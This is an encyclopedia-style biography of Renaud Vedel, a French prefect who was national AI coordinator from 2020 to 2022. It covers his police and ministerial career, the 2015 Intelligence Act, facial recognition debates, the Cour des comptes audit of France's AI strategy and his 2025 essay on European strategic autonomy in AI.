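# Renaud Vedel: French senior civil servant and national AI coordinator

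## Training and career at the Ministry of the Interior, to 2020

Renaud Vedel, a French senior civil servant, coordinated France's national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI) from March 2020 until 2022, then ran the office of the minister delegate for digital affairs. Before that he made his career in police administration and at the Ministry of the Interior, which is responsible for the police. His work concerned law, budgets and security policy until 2018, and he came to AI only late in that career.

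Most of the dates come from two short institutional biographies, both titled *Renaud Vedel*. One is on the AI policy website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The other is from the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental body that began in 2020 on a French and Canadian initiative. Such biographies usually rely on information from their subject, so they are good evidence for the posts Vedel held but weaker evidence for how much he did in them.

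### Training and first posts

Vedel comes from the Gard, in southern France. He graduated from Sciences Po Paris (the Paris institute of political studies), the University of Manchester and the École nationale d'administration (ENA), which trained France's senior civil servants from 1945. Candidates entered ENA by competitive examination, and graduates chose their first posts in order of their final ranking. The Institut national du service public replaced it on 1 January 2022 (Servir Alumni, 2025). Neither biography gives the year Vedel left ENA. GPAI credits him with 24 years of public service on a page that also mentions his March 2020 appointment, which puts his entry into the civil service around 1996 to 1998.

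Vedel began his career as what GPAI calls in English a "junior state local representative", a loose rendering of a post in the prefectoral service, most likely sub-prefect. A prefect represents the government in a department or a region, is responsible for public order there and checks that local councils act within the law. The UNJF course on administrative law explains that the office exists alongside elected councils because a French region is both a self-governing authority and a district of the central state, and the prefect heads the district. Sub-prefects assist the prefect, either in part of a department or in the prefect's own office.

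"Prefect" is also a rank, and an official can hold it without governing any territory. The president confers it by decree after the council of ministers has met. President Chirac used one decree, the Journal officiel's *Décret du 15 mai 2003 portant nomination d'un préfet* (2003), to make Michel Lalande, until then a personnel director at the Ministry of the Interior, both a prefect and the chief of staff of the Paris police prefect. A later holder of the same job told a hearing of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that he too became a prefect on taking it. Vedel has held the rank since 2012, the year he joined the interior minister's staff, and neither biography mentions a department or region in his charge.

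### Police administration and the Paris reform

GPAI credits Vedel with nine years in the national police, which, counting back from 2012, would have begun in about 2003. The posts it lists are administrative. He advised the director general, who commands the national police under the interior minister, in separate posts on budgets and on law, and was then secretary general of the Paris police prefecture. The OECD biography dates the legal post to 2005–2007, so the budgetary one probably came just before it. Michel Gaudin was director general until 2007 and then became prefect of police in Paris. Vedel moved to the Paris prefecture in the same year.

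Vedel worked at the Paris police prefecture until 2012, first as deputy director of the prefect's cabinet, the second-ranking post on the prefect's personal staff, and then as secretary general for administration, in charge of personnel, finances, buildings and legal affairs. Paris has had a separate prefect of police since 1800, while elsewhere in France one prefect handles both general administration and public order.

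The main reform of those years extended the territory of the prefect of police. Until 2009 the prefect commanded the everyday police only in Paris. In the three departments that border the city (Hauts-de-Seine, Seine-Saint-Denis and Val-de-Marne), each local police directorate worked under its own department's prefect. A decree of July 2009 placed all three directorates under the prefect of police from that September, and a new directorate for neighbourhood policing took charge of the capital and its inner suburbs. The departmental prefects kept their other functions.

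The case for the change was that offenders and crowds cross the city limits many times a day, while police commands had stopped at them. With a single chain of command, one officer could move reinforcements between Paris and Saint-Denis. The risk was that a commander responsible above all for order in the capital might draw officers out of the suburbs to secure it.

The government decided to create this enlarged force, and Vedel "participated" in the work, according to the OECD biography. He was at the prefecture at the time, but the biography does not date his move from the prefect's personal staff to the secretariat general. It is therefore unclear whether he worked on the reform as a political adviser or as the manager who had to arrange its staffing and budgets.

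### Ministerial staff, 2012 to 2016 or 2017

In 2012 Vedel became deputy director of the interior minister's cabinet, in charge of security policies. A French minister's cabinet is a team of personally chosen advisers who normally leave when the minister does. Its director is the minister's chief of staff and passes the minister's instructions to the permanent administration. The Journal officiel's *Arrêté du 27 août 2014 portant nomination au cabinet du ministre* (2014), for example, lists a prefect as director, two deputy directors, a special adviser, a head of the private office and a legal adviser.

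Interior Minister Manuel Valls became prime minister at the end of March 2014. Vedel joined the prime minister's staff that year as adviser on home affairs, security and intelligence. By August, the two deputy directors at the Interior Ministry were Eric Morvan and Pierre-Antoine Molina. The dates suggest that Vedel followed Valls.

The biographies give different dates for Vedel's departure. The OECD page ends the post in late 2016, while GPAI lists his government service as lasting until 2017. The OECD date fits a departure with Valls, who resigned in December 2016 to run for president. The GPAI date could mean that Vedel stayed on under Bernard Cazeneuve, who led the government until the following May, or it could be rounding, since GPAI gives one span, 2012 to 2017, for two different jobs. The OECD date is more exact and probably the better one. Neither page names a post for 2017, and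 his next known job begins in 2018.

### The 2015 Intelligence Act

The largest law in this part of his career was the Intelligence Act of 24 July 2015. Valls presented the bill in his own name on 19 March 2015, two months after the January attacks in Paris, together with the ministers of justice, defence and the interior (Assemblée nationale, *Projet de loi relatif au renseignement*, 2015). The government chose the accelerated procedure, which normally means one reading in each house.

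French law had regulated telephone tapping by the intelligence services since 1991, and later texts had dealt with access to communications records. Much of the services' other work, such as placing microphones or tracking devices, had no clear basis in statute. The Act brought these methods into a new book of the internal security code. It listed the purposes for which the services may use them and generally required the prime minister's authorisation. Before deciding, the prime minister must seek the opinion of a new independent commission, the CNCTR (Commission nationale de contrôle des techniques de renseignement). If the prime minister overrides an unfavourable opinion, the commission can take the matter to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

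The provision that drew most criticism allowed automated analysis of connection data, that is, of the records showing who communicated with whom, when and by what means, without the content. It worked in stages:

1. For the prevention of terrorism only, the prime minister could order telecoms operators and online services to run an automated process on their networks. The authorisation had to specify the parameters of the search, and the first one lasted two months.
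2. The process looked for patterns of connection that might reveal a terrorist threat. It could keep only data that matched its parameters, and it could not identify anyone.
3. If it found a match, the prime minister could authorise the services to identify the person, after a further opinion from the CNCTR.
4. The services then had sixty days to use the data, and had to destroy them afterwards unless serious evidence confirmed the threat.

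Supporters of such a system argue that it can find people the services do not already suspect, which a watch list cannot do. Critics called the devices "black boxes" and objected that searching for a few suspicious patterns means processing everyone's records. In a population of 60 million, a process that wrongly flags one person in a hundred would produce 600,000 false leads, with the handful of real plotters somewhere among them. Much narrower parameters reduce that number but miss more of the real plotters. Parliament at first allowed the method only until the end of 2018, and made it permanent in 2021.

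The president of the Republic, the president of the Senate and more than sixty deputies referred the Act to the Conseil constitutionnel, the constitutional court, which ruled on 23 July 2015. It upheld the automated analysis. According to its commentary on the decision, it struck down the "operational urgency" procedure, which would have let the services act first, without the prime minister's authorisation or the commission's opinion. It also struck down the article on surveillance of international communications, because Parliament had left too many of the rules to decrees.

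Vedel's part in the Act is hard to measure. According to the OECD biography, he contributed to its "development and implementation" under the prime minister's authority. This seems plausible, because the bill came from the prime minister, the new system ran through the prime minister's office, and Vedel was the adviser there on intelligence. But four ministers signed the bill and both houses amended it. Nothing connects him with a particular article, including the one on automated analysis, which is the closest his known work came to AI before 2018.

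### AI coordinator at the ministry, 2018 to 2020

Vedel became the Ministry of the Interior's coordinator for AI in 2018. President Macron launched the national AI strategy at the end of that March, and the ministry was working out its own position. In January, the opposition deputy Guillaume Larrivé had asked what the government intended to do with AI in internal security, and the ministry replied on 11 September (Assemblée nationale, *Intelligence artificielle. Stratégie dans le domaine de la sécurité intérieure*, 2018). It described AI as an opportunity for the security forces and a source of new threats, including cyberattacks and drones. It added that some regulations would have to change, for instance to fit self-driving cars into road safety.

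The reply is the best guide to what his job covered, though it is the ministry's text and does not show what he personally wrote or decided. His title suggests that he coordinated work across the ministry's services but was not in charge of any of them. Neither biography lists another digital post for him there. The OECD page is slightly confusing because it heads his entry with his later national title and places that post at the Ministry of the Interior, where he had held only the ministerial one.

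The public record of Vedel's work at the ministry concerns facial recognition. By 2019 the police already used it on recorded images. *Article qui fait le point sur la reconnaissance faciale* (2019), an investigation by the French technology news site Next INpact, describes the main tool, a criminal records file known as the TAJ. The file held 18.9 million entries on people whom the police had implicated in offences, and investigators could compare a face from a surveillance camera with its nearly 8 million photographs. The law was unclear on live recognition in the street, which the data protection authority, the CNIL, had opposed in a research project that involved the Paris police prefecture.

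Officials and manufacturers wanted a law that would permit trials of facial recognition. Franco, Fourets and colleagues (2019) made the case at length in *Reconnaissance faciale*. They were eleven members of a course at INHESJ, a state institute for security and justice studies, and they list Vedel, as prefect and ministerial coordinator for AI, among the 33 people they met. They argued that French companies had good technology but few customers at home, partly because the rules made trials difficult. They proposed a decree to allow experiments, after an opinion from the CNIL, and a gradual deployment that explicitly excluded mass surveillance. The recommendations are the group's own, and the list shows only that they consulted Vedel.

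Vedel gave his own view on 24 September 2019 at Technopolice, a conference on police technology. He said France had to accept a balance between use by the state and measures to protect civil liberties. Otherwise, he warned, the technology would mature abroad and French manufacturers, though world leaders, would "lose this race". Next INpact, which the organisers had not allowed to attend, took the remark from *L'Essor*, a newspaper for the gendarmerie (France's military police force). The remark is a sentence or two from a longer speech, in which he may have said more about the safeguards he had in mind.

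The surviving argument is mainly industrial, and it was common at the time. Cédric O, the junior minister for digital affairs, also wanted experiments so that French manufacturers could make progress, according to Félix Tréguer's *In France, the eternal return of facial recognition*. Tréguer, a member of the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, recalls speaking against the technology that September at gendarmerie headquarters, before police officials, prefects, scientists and industrialists. This was very probably the same event, though he does not mention Vedel. He argues that live recognition amounts to a permanent identity check on everyone who goes out with an uncovered face, and that no safeguard makes it compatible with a democratic way of life.

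In his remark, Vedel took for granted that the state has legitimate uses for facial recognition, and asked under what rules, and with whose products, it should pursue them. Opponents disputed that premise. Arthur Messaud, a lawyer at La Quadrature du Net, made the legal objection three months later at a conference at the Assemblée nationale (proceedings in Renaissance Numérique's *Reconnaissance faciale*, 2020). European law lets the police use biometric data to identify a person only where this is absolutely necessary. Messaud said the proposals failed this test because they merely sped up existing police work, which people could still do themselves. Jean Lessi, the secretary general of the CNIL, was less categorical and wanted to judge each use on its merits, but he too insisted that the country should decide what was desirable before its engineers studied what was possible. The danger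 of losing a market to foreign firms does not answer either man's objection, because it is a reason to hurry only once the public has decided that it wants the technology.

The law on trials was not passed while Vedel was at the ministry, and Tréguer wrote in 2025 that the police still had no legal power to use facial recognition live. In March 2020 the prime minister made Vedel national coordinator for AI, as Hôtel de Matignon's *Nomination de M. Renaud Vedel comme Coordinateur national pour l’intelligence artificielle* (2020) announced.

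## National AI coordinator, 2020 to 2022

In March 2020, Vedel took over the national AI strategy that Macron had launched two years earlier with 1.5 billion euros of public money over five years. The strategy was based on a report by Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament whom the government had asked in September 2017 to propose a plan for AI. Villani delivered the report in March 2018, shortly before the launch. When the prime minister's office announced Vedel's appointment, it listed three priorities: attracting talent and investment, spreading AI and data science, and building an ethical model that balanced innovation with the protection of fundamental rights.

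### From the prime minister's services to the Ministry of the Economy

Villani had recommended central coordination of the ministries' work, and Bertrand Pailhès, an engineer, was the first coordinator. The junior minister for digital affairs, Mounir Mahjoubi, appointed him to a post in the DINSIC, the state's digital directorate within the prime minister's services. Télécom Paris, his former engineering school, announced the appointment on 25 September 2018 in *Mounir Mahjoubi nomme Bertrand Pailhès* (2018). The Cour des comptes, France's public audit court, dates the first coordinator's term from February 2018 to November 2019 in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025). The Cour is usually the better source, but its starting date would put a coordinator in place before the strategy existed.

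In September 2019, Pailhès described the job to members of parliament at a hearing of OPECST, the parliamentary office that evaluates scientific and technological choices (*Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la stratégie d'intelligence artificielle*, 2019). Research, the economy, health, the armed forces and public administration each had a ministerial team of five to ten people working on AI. Pailhès brought these teams together, checked that ministries did what they had announced, and took up subjects that no ministry was responsible for, such as ethics. Villani, who was at the hearing, mentioned a spreadsheet of some sixty lines in which Pailhès tracked the strategy's progress, but Pailhès did not want to build an elaborate reporting system. Some administrations started AI projects without consulting him, and he cited the customs service's use of data as a subject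 he did not follow directly.

Prime Minister Édouard Philippe appointed Vedel on 9 March 2020, about four months after Pailhès left. The task was still to coordinate the strategy between ministries, but the post moved to the Direction générale des entreprises (DGE), the enterprise directorate of the Ministry of the Economy. The Cour des comptes attributed the move to the importance of industry and of spreading AI through the economy. The change brought the coordinator closer to companies, but it also took him out of the prime minister's services and put him inside one of the ministries whose work he had to coordinate.

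According to GPAI's biography, *Renaud Vedel*, his mandate still came from the prime minister, through a mission letter. That would have helped him with ministries that did not answer to the DGE. The appointment also replaced an engineer with a prefect whose only previous AI post had been at the Ministry of the Interior. Matignon stressed his solid experience of the state and added that he would draw on the research laboratories. He was a reasonable choice for a job that consisted largely of getting ministries to cooperate.

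### What the coordinator could decide

When Vedel left in 2022, the Ministry of the Economy advertised his job. According to a summary of the notice in the trade publication ActuIA, the unit consisted of the coordinator, one deputy and interns. It does not seem to have grown much since. The Cour des comptes also describes a very small team, and the DGE's *Adjoint(e) au coordonnateur national pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) is a vacancy notice for the same deputy's post.

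The coordinator's formal remit was to draw up the strategy, oversee its execution, act as the contact on AI for the whole of the state and represent French policy abroad. But he needed his governing committee's approval for the strategic actions he wanted to take, and he depended on other administrations to carry them out.

The coordinator prepared spending proposals with the SGPI (Secrétariat général pour l'investissement), which manages the state's investment programmes for the prime minister, but he could not authorise the spending himself. He led a steering committee that included the SGPI, nine ministries, the digital directorate, the computer science institute Inria and the national health data platform. From October 2021 a second committee included the bodies that run calls for projects and pay out grants, mainly the research funding agency ANR and the public investment bank Bpifrance.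 The Cour des comptes describes the approval procedure for 2023 to 2025, when the committees had changed little. The SGPI signs each investment decision, and anything above 15 million euros also needs approval from an executive committee of senior directors and then from the prime minister, which takes several months.

As coordinator, Vedel gave advisory opinions on draft rules such as the European Union's AI Act, which he later criticised in print. He had more freedom in choosing what to propose, whom to involve and how to present the strategy in public.

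Other bodies also steered most of the programme, as the Cour's figures for the first phase make clear.

| Part of the strategy, 2018–2022 | Steered by | Planned (€ million) | Committed (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Inria | 445 | 588 |
| Defence and security | Ministry of the Armed Forces | 410 | 366 |
| Public administration and data | State digital directorate | 154 | 204 |
| Economy | DGE | 390 | 114 |
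| Higher education, except doctorates | – | 128 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,527 | 1,272 |

Three quarters of the money the state committed went to research and defence. Inria had coordinated the research part since June 2019, before Vedel arrived, and the Ministry of the Armed Forces ran the defence part outside the strategy's structures. The coordinator had been moved to the DGE because of the strategy's economic part, which received less than a third of the planned sum.

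These amounts are approximate. The administrations had great difficulty reconstructing them for the auditors, and the official figures had changed between announcements. In 2019, for instance, Pailhès put research at about 700 million euros, well above either figure in the table.

### The speech of June 2020

Vedel presented his plans on 29 June 2020, sixteen weeks after his appointment, at an online conference of the French association for artificial intelligence. He spoke alongside his deputy, Nicolas Amar. ActuIA's report (2020) attributes most of the remarks to both men, so it is hard to tell who said what.

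They began by reviewing what France had done since 2018, including the budget, a group of new research institutes and the creation of GPAI. They said the strategy now had to become "a real national strategy", with local authorities and people from more professions taking part. The aim was to keep France among the top five countries in AI.

Education was one of the new fields. Vedel and Amar admitted that it was much less advanced than health, where France had a rich stock of medical and administrative data. They thought AI could personalise learning by adapting the pace to each pupil and by recommending the exercises that worked best for that pupil, much as recommendation engines suggest films. They expected teachers to worry, and assured them that nobody planned to take the teacher "out of the game". The teacher would still run the class while the software gave each pupil some individual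 help.

The plans for ecology were at an earlier stage. The ministry for the ecological transition was setting up an "Ecolab" to assemble the necessary datasets and then test uses of AI in areas such as transport, energy, the circular economy and smart cities. In transport, better predictions might reduce congestion and shorten journeys.

The two men said France would need 7,500 more data scientists over four years, bringing its AI workforce to 21,500, and that the state would finance more than 300 doctoral theses. They wanted more specialists with three-year degrees, since French specialists tended to take longer courses than was usual elsewhere, and proposed retraining engineers who already knew the mathematics. They also wanted to help people in existing occupations adapt, including those put off by keyboards and screens.

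These promises were only partly kept. The Cour des comptes counts about 300 doctoral contracts in the first phase, close to the number announced. But the state spent nothing on the higher education part of the strategy, although the new research institutes did some teaching. It also cancelled a 77-million-euro research programme on digital technology and education after more than two years of preparation, even though the prime minister had announced its launch in October 2021. The first phase's budget never included a separate allocation for ecology. As coordinator, Vedel could propose new fields but had no power to fund them, so he could not ensure that the promises were kept.

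### The second phase

The government launched the second phase of the strategy on 8 November 2021 as part of France 2030, a 54-billion-euro investment plan that Macron had announced the month before. The first phase had concentrated on research, and the second was to train people and turn that research into commercial products. It contained 25 measures in four areas: training, embedded AI (systems that run inside a machine such as a car), trustworthy AI, and the spread of AI through the economy. One target was to win 10 to 15 per cent of the world market for embedded AI by 2025, according to *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, a written question that the deputy Antoine Valentin put to the government in July 2026.

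Published figures for the budget differ. ActuIA gives 1.2 billion euros of national public funding, while a press release from the Gouvernement français (2023) puts the phase at 2.2 billion. The Cour des comptes figure is the most useful because it separates the state's planned contribution, 1.5 billion, from the total of 2.1 billion. The state set aside only 1.055 billion, about a third less than it had promised. The cuts came after Vedel's term, when the government reallocated money within France 2030 in 2023.

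Vedel had been in the post for twenty months when the second phase began, and drawing up the strategy was part of his job, so he and his deputy probably did much of the preparation. The government chose the measures and announced them, and no source links him to a particular one.

Very little of the money was committed while he was coordinator. The second phase came to include six programmes for research and higher education, which together were allocated two thirds of its budget. Only one of them, for skills and future occupations, had any committed funds by the time he left. The largest, a group of university centres called "IA Clusters", had none from November 2021 until November 2024.

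The Cour criticises the government for launching the plan without first evaluating the whole of the first phase, which could have shown what measures were worth continuing. It also criticises the plan for not anticipating generative AI, which produces text or images. The second criticism is partly hindsight, because ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a year after the launch, and the scientists whom the state consulted about its AI research programme had not made generative AI a priority either.

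In 2022 BigScience, a research project that used the French public supercomputer Jean Zay, produced Bloom, a language model that the Cour considers similar in performance to OpenAI's GPT-3. Nobody turned it into a product like ChatGPT. The Cour blames the lack of a strong body to follow the project and bring in enough companies and money. The failure was at least partly one of coordination, but fixing it would have required far more than a two-person office.

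### The Global Partnership on AI

GPAI held its annual summit in Paris on 11 and 12 November 2021, three days after the launch of the second phase. France took over the presidency from Canada and held it until November 2022. GPAI brought together experts to advise governments on trustworthy AI, the effects of AI on work, data governance, and innovation. It could publish reports and run projects but could not make rules.

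Vedel co-chaired the steering committee of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI). The role probably came with his job, since the 2022 notice required the coordinator to be a driving force in international collaborations such as GPAI. The partnership's French funding also came from the national strategy, under public administration. GPAI's biography of Vedel doesn't include the dates of his co-chairmanship or any decisions he made in the role.

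### The Cour des comptes on the strategy's results

The Cour's report of November 2025 covers the strategy since 2018. Vedel coordinated it from March 2020 to July 2022, a little over two of the first phase's five years, and the auditors do not judge his term separately.

They are most positive about research. An international jury had chosen four interdisciplinary institutes in April 2019, before Vedel's appointment. The institutes signed their agreements with the state in the summer of 2020 and only really began work in 2021. They have 150 research chairs between them, and the state financed another 43 elsewhere in 2020. It also enlarged Jean Zay three times between March 2020 and June 2022, but demand exceeded capacity each time, even as its power rose from 16 to 37 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second).

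The results for business were weaker. In one programme, companies and public bodies set problems for AI start-ups to solve, but a DGE evaluation found that the sponsors adopted the resulting technology in only about one case in ten. France also attracted fewer foreign researchers than hoped, which some of those involved put down to low salaries and a lack of help settling in.

The Cour criticizes the coordination of the first phase. More than twenty bodies were directly involved in running it, and their roles were not always spelled out. The state gradually stopped tracking its indicators of progress and did not adopt new ones until 2024. Pailhès was still keeping his spreadsheet in September 2019, and the Cour first reported the problem in April 2023. At least part of the decline therefore probably happened during Vedel's term, though the months without a coordinator before and after it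 cannot have helped. His office can fairly be criticized for this, because tracking progress needed little money and no formal authority over the ministries.

The auditors do credit the successive coordinators, together with Bpifrance, Inria and others, with an essential role in building a French AI community in which researchers, start-ups, large companies and investors know and work with one another. The value of this network is hard to measure, but many of the people they consulted saw it as one of the strategy's main benefits. It grew fastest in the second phase, so Vedel deserves only part of the credit.

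The national coordinator could do little about the political dispute over the national health data platform. The platform opened early, in April 2020, because of the pandemic, and stored its data with a large American cloud company. In October 2020 the Conseil d'État found that it could not entirely rule out requests for the data from American intelligence services. The government promised to move to a European provider within two years but missed the deadline. In January 2022 the state, expecting a refusal, stopped seeking the data protection authority's permission to copy the main health databases to the platform. The Cour mentions the efforts of the coordinator's office and a DGE study of French cloud services, but the debate remained about where to store the data, and hardly anyone weighed the risk against the medical benefits of using them.

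The figures for 2023 to 2025 cover the tenure of Vedel's successor. By 30 June 2025 the state had committed 830 million euros of the second phase's budget and paid out 289 million. Only 10 million of the whole budget was for helping companies adopt AI, supposedly the central aim. However, France rose from thirteenth to fifth place in the Global AI Index between September 2024 and September 2025. The Cour's first recommendation was to strengthen coordination between ministries with a dedicated general secretariat, a much more substantial structure than the office Vedel had run.

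### The end of the term and his successors

Vedel left on 13 July 2022 to become director of cabinet to Jean-Noël Barrot, the minister delegate for digital affairs. The ministry advertised the coordinator's post as vacant from 1 October. On 26 January 2023 Barrot, the research minister Sylvie Retailleau and the head of the SGPI announced Guillaume Avrin's appointment as coordinator, a post that stayed at the DGE. Avrin was an engineer with a doctorate in robotics and neuroscience, and had run the AI department of the national metrology and testing laboratory.

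Avrin held the post until June 2025, according to ActuIA, and then joined a start-up. The next gap was longer, lasting eight months by Valentin's count, from July 2025 to March 2026. Valentin complained that nobody had steered a "national priority" in that time. Funding kept growing, and in June 2026 Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu promised another 655 million euros for AI (franceinfo, *La France va investir 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires*, 2026). Avrin's successor, whom Valentin does not name, has coordinated the strategy since March 2026. Anne Le Hénanff, the minister delegate for AI and digital affairs, answers for it in parliament, most recently at a Senate hearing on 4 November (Molierac, *Souveraineté et emplois*, 2026).

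## Minister's chief of staff from 2022, and his published views on AI

On 13 July 2022 Vedel became chief of staff (director of cabinet) to Jean-Noël Barrot, the minister delegate for the digital transition and telecommunications. Barrot, an economist, had joined the government nine days earlier and worked under the minister for the economy. Vedel therefore stayed in the ministry that had housed the coordinator's post, but moved from its administration to a minister's political staff.

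### In Barrot's office

The portfolio was much wider than AI, covering telecoms networks, cloud services and online platforms. Its main bill, on online safety and competition in the cloud market, became law in May 2024. At his first committee hearing in the Assemblée nationale, Barrot told the deputies that his cabinet, which Vedel ran, was at their disposal at any time.

The office dealt with the second phase of the national AI strategy and the sudden arrival of generative AI. In February 2023 Barrot asked the national digital ethics committee for an opinion on systems like ChatGPT, and that September the government set up an expert commission on AI under the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot.

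The largest file was the AI Act. The European Commission had proposed it in April 2021, and the member states agreed their common position in December 2022, days after ChatGPT appeared. Negotiators then had to decide what to do about large general-purpose models, which the original proposal had hardly covered. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for such models and suggested codes of conduct instead. They got only part of what they wanted, as the agreement of December 2023 put legal duties on the developers of all general-purpose models, with heavier ones for the most powerful.

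No source describes Vedel's own part in these talks. A minister's chief of staff would normally see the briefing papers for a negotiation of this size, but the French position was the whole government's, and the president took a close interest in it.

Barrot held the digital post until 11 January 2024, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Jean-Noël Barrot*. Vedel's appointment probably ended no later than Barrot's, although no known order gives the date.

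### After the ministry

In 2024 a temporary commission on AI heard Vedel as a former national coordinator. The commission belonged to the CESE, the economic, social and environmental council, in which employers, unions and associations advise the government and parliament, and it was preparing an opinion on how public policy should adapt to AI. CESE's *Il faut prendre en compte les caractéristiques des nouvelles technologies* (2024), published on 19 September, quotes one sentence from his evidence, in which he said that when a new technology like AI goes into products and services, it is important to consider its characteristics to limit the risks. This is close to the reasoning of the AI Act, but too general to show what he thought of any particular rule.

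In spring 2025 Vedel published a four-page essay whose title translates as "Mastering AI, a condition for strengthening French and European strategic autonomy". It appeared in *L'intelligence artificielle* (2025), by Firmin Le Bodo, Le Hénanff and colleagues. This was a special issue of the review of Horizons, the party of Édouard Philippe, who as prime minister had made Vedel coordinator in 2020. The issue also includes outside experts, so Vedel's contribution does not mean he belongs to the party. The author note describes him as a senior civil servant and lists only past posts. His current post is unknown.

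### Power, limits and misuse

The essay presents AI as a general-purpose technology, economists' term for inventions such as electricity that spread through the whole economy and set off further inventions. Vedel points out that AI has also become a tool of scientific research, citing the 2024 Nobel prizes in physics and "biology" (actually the chemistry prize, for work on proteins). He concludes that the nations, "or empires", that master AI or can charge others for access to it will gain a strategic advantage and redistribute power between states.

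This is plausible, but it depends on a few countries being able to control access. Vedel does not discuss open models, which anyone can download. They make access harder to sell or withhold, though a country still needs chips to run them.

He then tries to demystify AI, explaining that the programs use advanced mathematics to store knowledge in compressed form, as positions in a space where related things lie close together. This lets them work with material that computers used to handle badly, such as images, ordinary language and protein structures. But he thinks these representations are superficial, and that AI systems have no conceptual picture of the world, lack the brain's versatility, cannot plan subtle sequences of actions and often make crude mistakes.

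The claim about planning is now outdated, though it was defensible in spring 2025, when AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps) still tended to lose track during long projects. A year later, Jarred Sumner described a much harder case in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, consisted of about 535,000 lines of code in the language Zig. Anthropic's model Claude converted it to another language, Rust, in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

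In a conversion like this, thousands of changes depend on one another, and an agent has to choose an order, test the results and go back when something breaks. The job was easier because the agent could check its work against the existing program and the engineer could step in, but a system that could not plan sequences of actions would still not have finished it. Vedel's claim about concepts is harder to judge because he does not say what would count as having a concept.

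Vedel singles out the danger of misuse, above all in the information sphere, where images, video and sound stop being reliable evidence unless someone can guarantee where they came from. He does not consider systems that might act against their users' wishes, and he has no reason to if, as he writes, the largest models have no real autonomy from people. But if agents can plan and act over days, his list of risks looks incomplete.

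### Europe's lag

Vedel considers Europe clearly behind America and China in investment, basic technologies, supercomputers, cloud services and the speed at which companies adopt AI. He rejects both resignation and the idea that one burst of political will could reverse the trend. He argues that recovery, like rearmament, would take continuous and laborious effort, with long-term investment, more combative entrepreneurs and quicker regulators. He does not examine how much the French strategy he had coordinated helped, though he was unusually well placed to do so.

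His first proposal concerns schools. He complains that France and Germany still do not teach computing as a core subject like biology or physics, whereas Britain chose to do so in 2014. He expects the delay to hold back growth for decades, and he links it to public fear of digital technology, which he says is twice as high as in Asia. He adds that France trains too few mid-level technicians, a concern he and his deputy had already raised in their June 2020 speech.

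Vedel's complaint is broadly fair, although French schools have changed more than he suggests. Since 2019 all pupils in the first year of the general and technological lycée have taken an introductory digital course, and pupils in the last two years of the general lycée can choose computer science as a specialism. Most pupils still take only the one short course, at about fifteen, so computing has a much smaller place in their schooling than physics. His link between schooling and public fear is weaker, because many things could explain why Europeans worry more than Asians, and he gives no evidence that programming lessons would change this.

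He is more positive about finance. French venture capital has grown a great deal, and he says European start-ups give a better return on investment than American ones. But he writes that Europe has almost no investors able to support a company once it needs more than 100 million euros, because European capital markets remain too national. He adds that only 5 per cent of European innovation funding goes to start-ups. He gives no sources for these figures.

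A large deal a few months later fits his diagnosis fairly well. In September 2025 Mistral, the leading French developer of AI models, raised 1.7 billion euros. About 1.3 billion came from the lead investor, the Dutch industrial company ASML, and American investors such as Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz also took part. Most of the money was therefore European, but it did not come from the kind of growth fund that Vedel says is missing.

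In the essay, Vedel also cites ASML as a model for what Europe should aim at. Chip manufacturers everywhere depend on its machines, which partly compensates for Europe's weakness in designing and producing AI chips. Since Europe could not afford to make everything itself, he wants it to become indispensable in a few sectors, so that the countries it depends on also depend on it.

He makes an exception for the cloud, the rented computing and storage on which most digital services run. Europe depends almost entirely on American suppliers for it, and he regards this as a serious vulnerability even though the suppliers compete with one another. He would accept better-secured services run jointly with American companies, but also wants support for a fully sovereign European industry over the next decade. He had seen the problem as coordinator, when the same dependence was the central issue in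 the dispute over the health data platform. He leaves open how much this would cost and whether public bodies should have to buy from European suppliers, probably the hardest questions.

Marc Faddoul, who runs the non-governmental organisation AI Forensics, sets different priorities in the same issue. He warns that the promises of new AI models remain unproven and that betting on them is risky. He notes that a computing centre costs billions of euros, while infrastructure for an open social media protocol would cost millions. Vedel is far more confident than Faddoul that AI itself will decide who has power.

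### Data and copyright

Vedel argues that European data protection law descends from rules written for the databases of the 1970s. Those rules are based on an organisation collecting personal data and processing it for a stated purpose. With AI, the processing happens in stages: a company trains a model, specialises it, corrects its biases, connects it to outside documents and uses it in a product. It is often unclear how the old rules apply to each stage.

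He criticises the European data protection authorities' first joint opinion on AI models, issued in December 2024, as "very late" and piecemeal. He fears that unless regulators act faster, Europe will not develop its own AI for health or education, since both need personal data. The delay was shorter in France, where the national authority, the CNIL, published its first recommendations on developing AI in April 2024.

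He also argues that very strict limits on data can themselves produce discrimination, because a system works reliably for everyone only if its developers have enough data on every group of users. The European Union has since accepted a version of this argument. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lets developers and users of any AI system process sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, to find and correct bias. They may do so only where it is strictly necessary and other data, including artificial data, would not work, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. The regulation does not give companies the wider access to personal data that Vedel wants for training.

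Vedel calls for boldness on copyright. He believes AI will eventually create new income from which to pay authors and other rights holders, but not immediately. In his view, Europe can therefore either take an economic gamble and proceed by trial and error for a few years, or risk a blockage that would kill innovation. He insists that neither rights holders nor innovators should come first. In practice, however, a few years of trial and error would favour developers, who would use the works now while authors waited for payment. He does not propose any arrangement, such as an interim levy, to share the risk.

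### His view of the AI Act

Vedel had given advisory opinions on the draft as coordinator, and he supports much of the result. He describes two of its duties as matters of consensus: developers must mark AI-generated content, and people must be told when they are dealing with a machine. He also approves of the rules for high-risk systems. These are either safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, or systems for sensitive uses such as recruitment, policing and border control. Their providers must manage risks, check their data, keep technical documentation and monitor the systems in use. Vedel thinks these obligations are justified where a system could fail dangerously or discriminate, and he considers the risk of discrimination inherent in all statistical methods.

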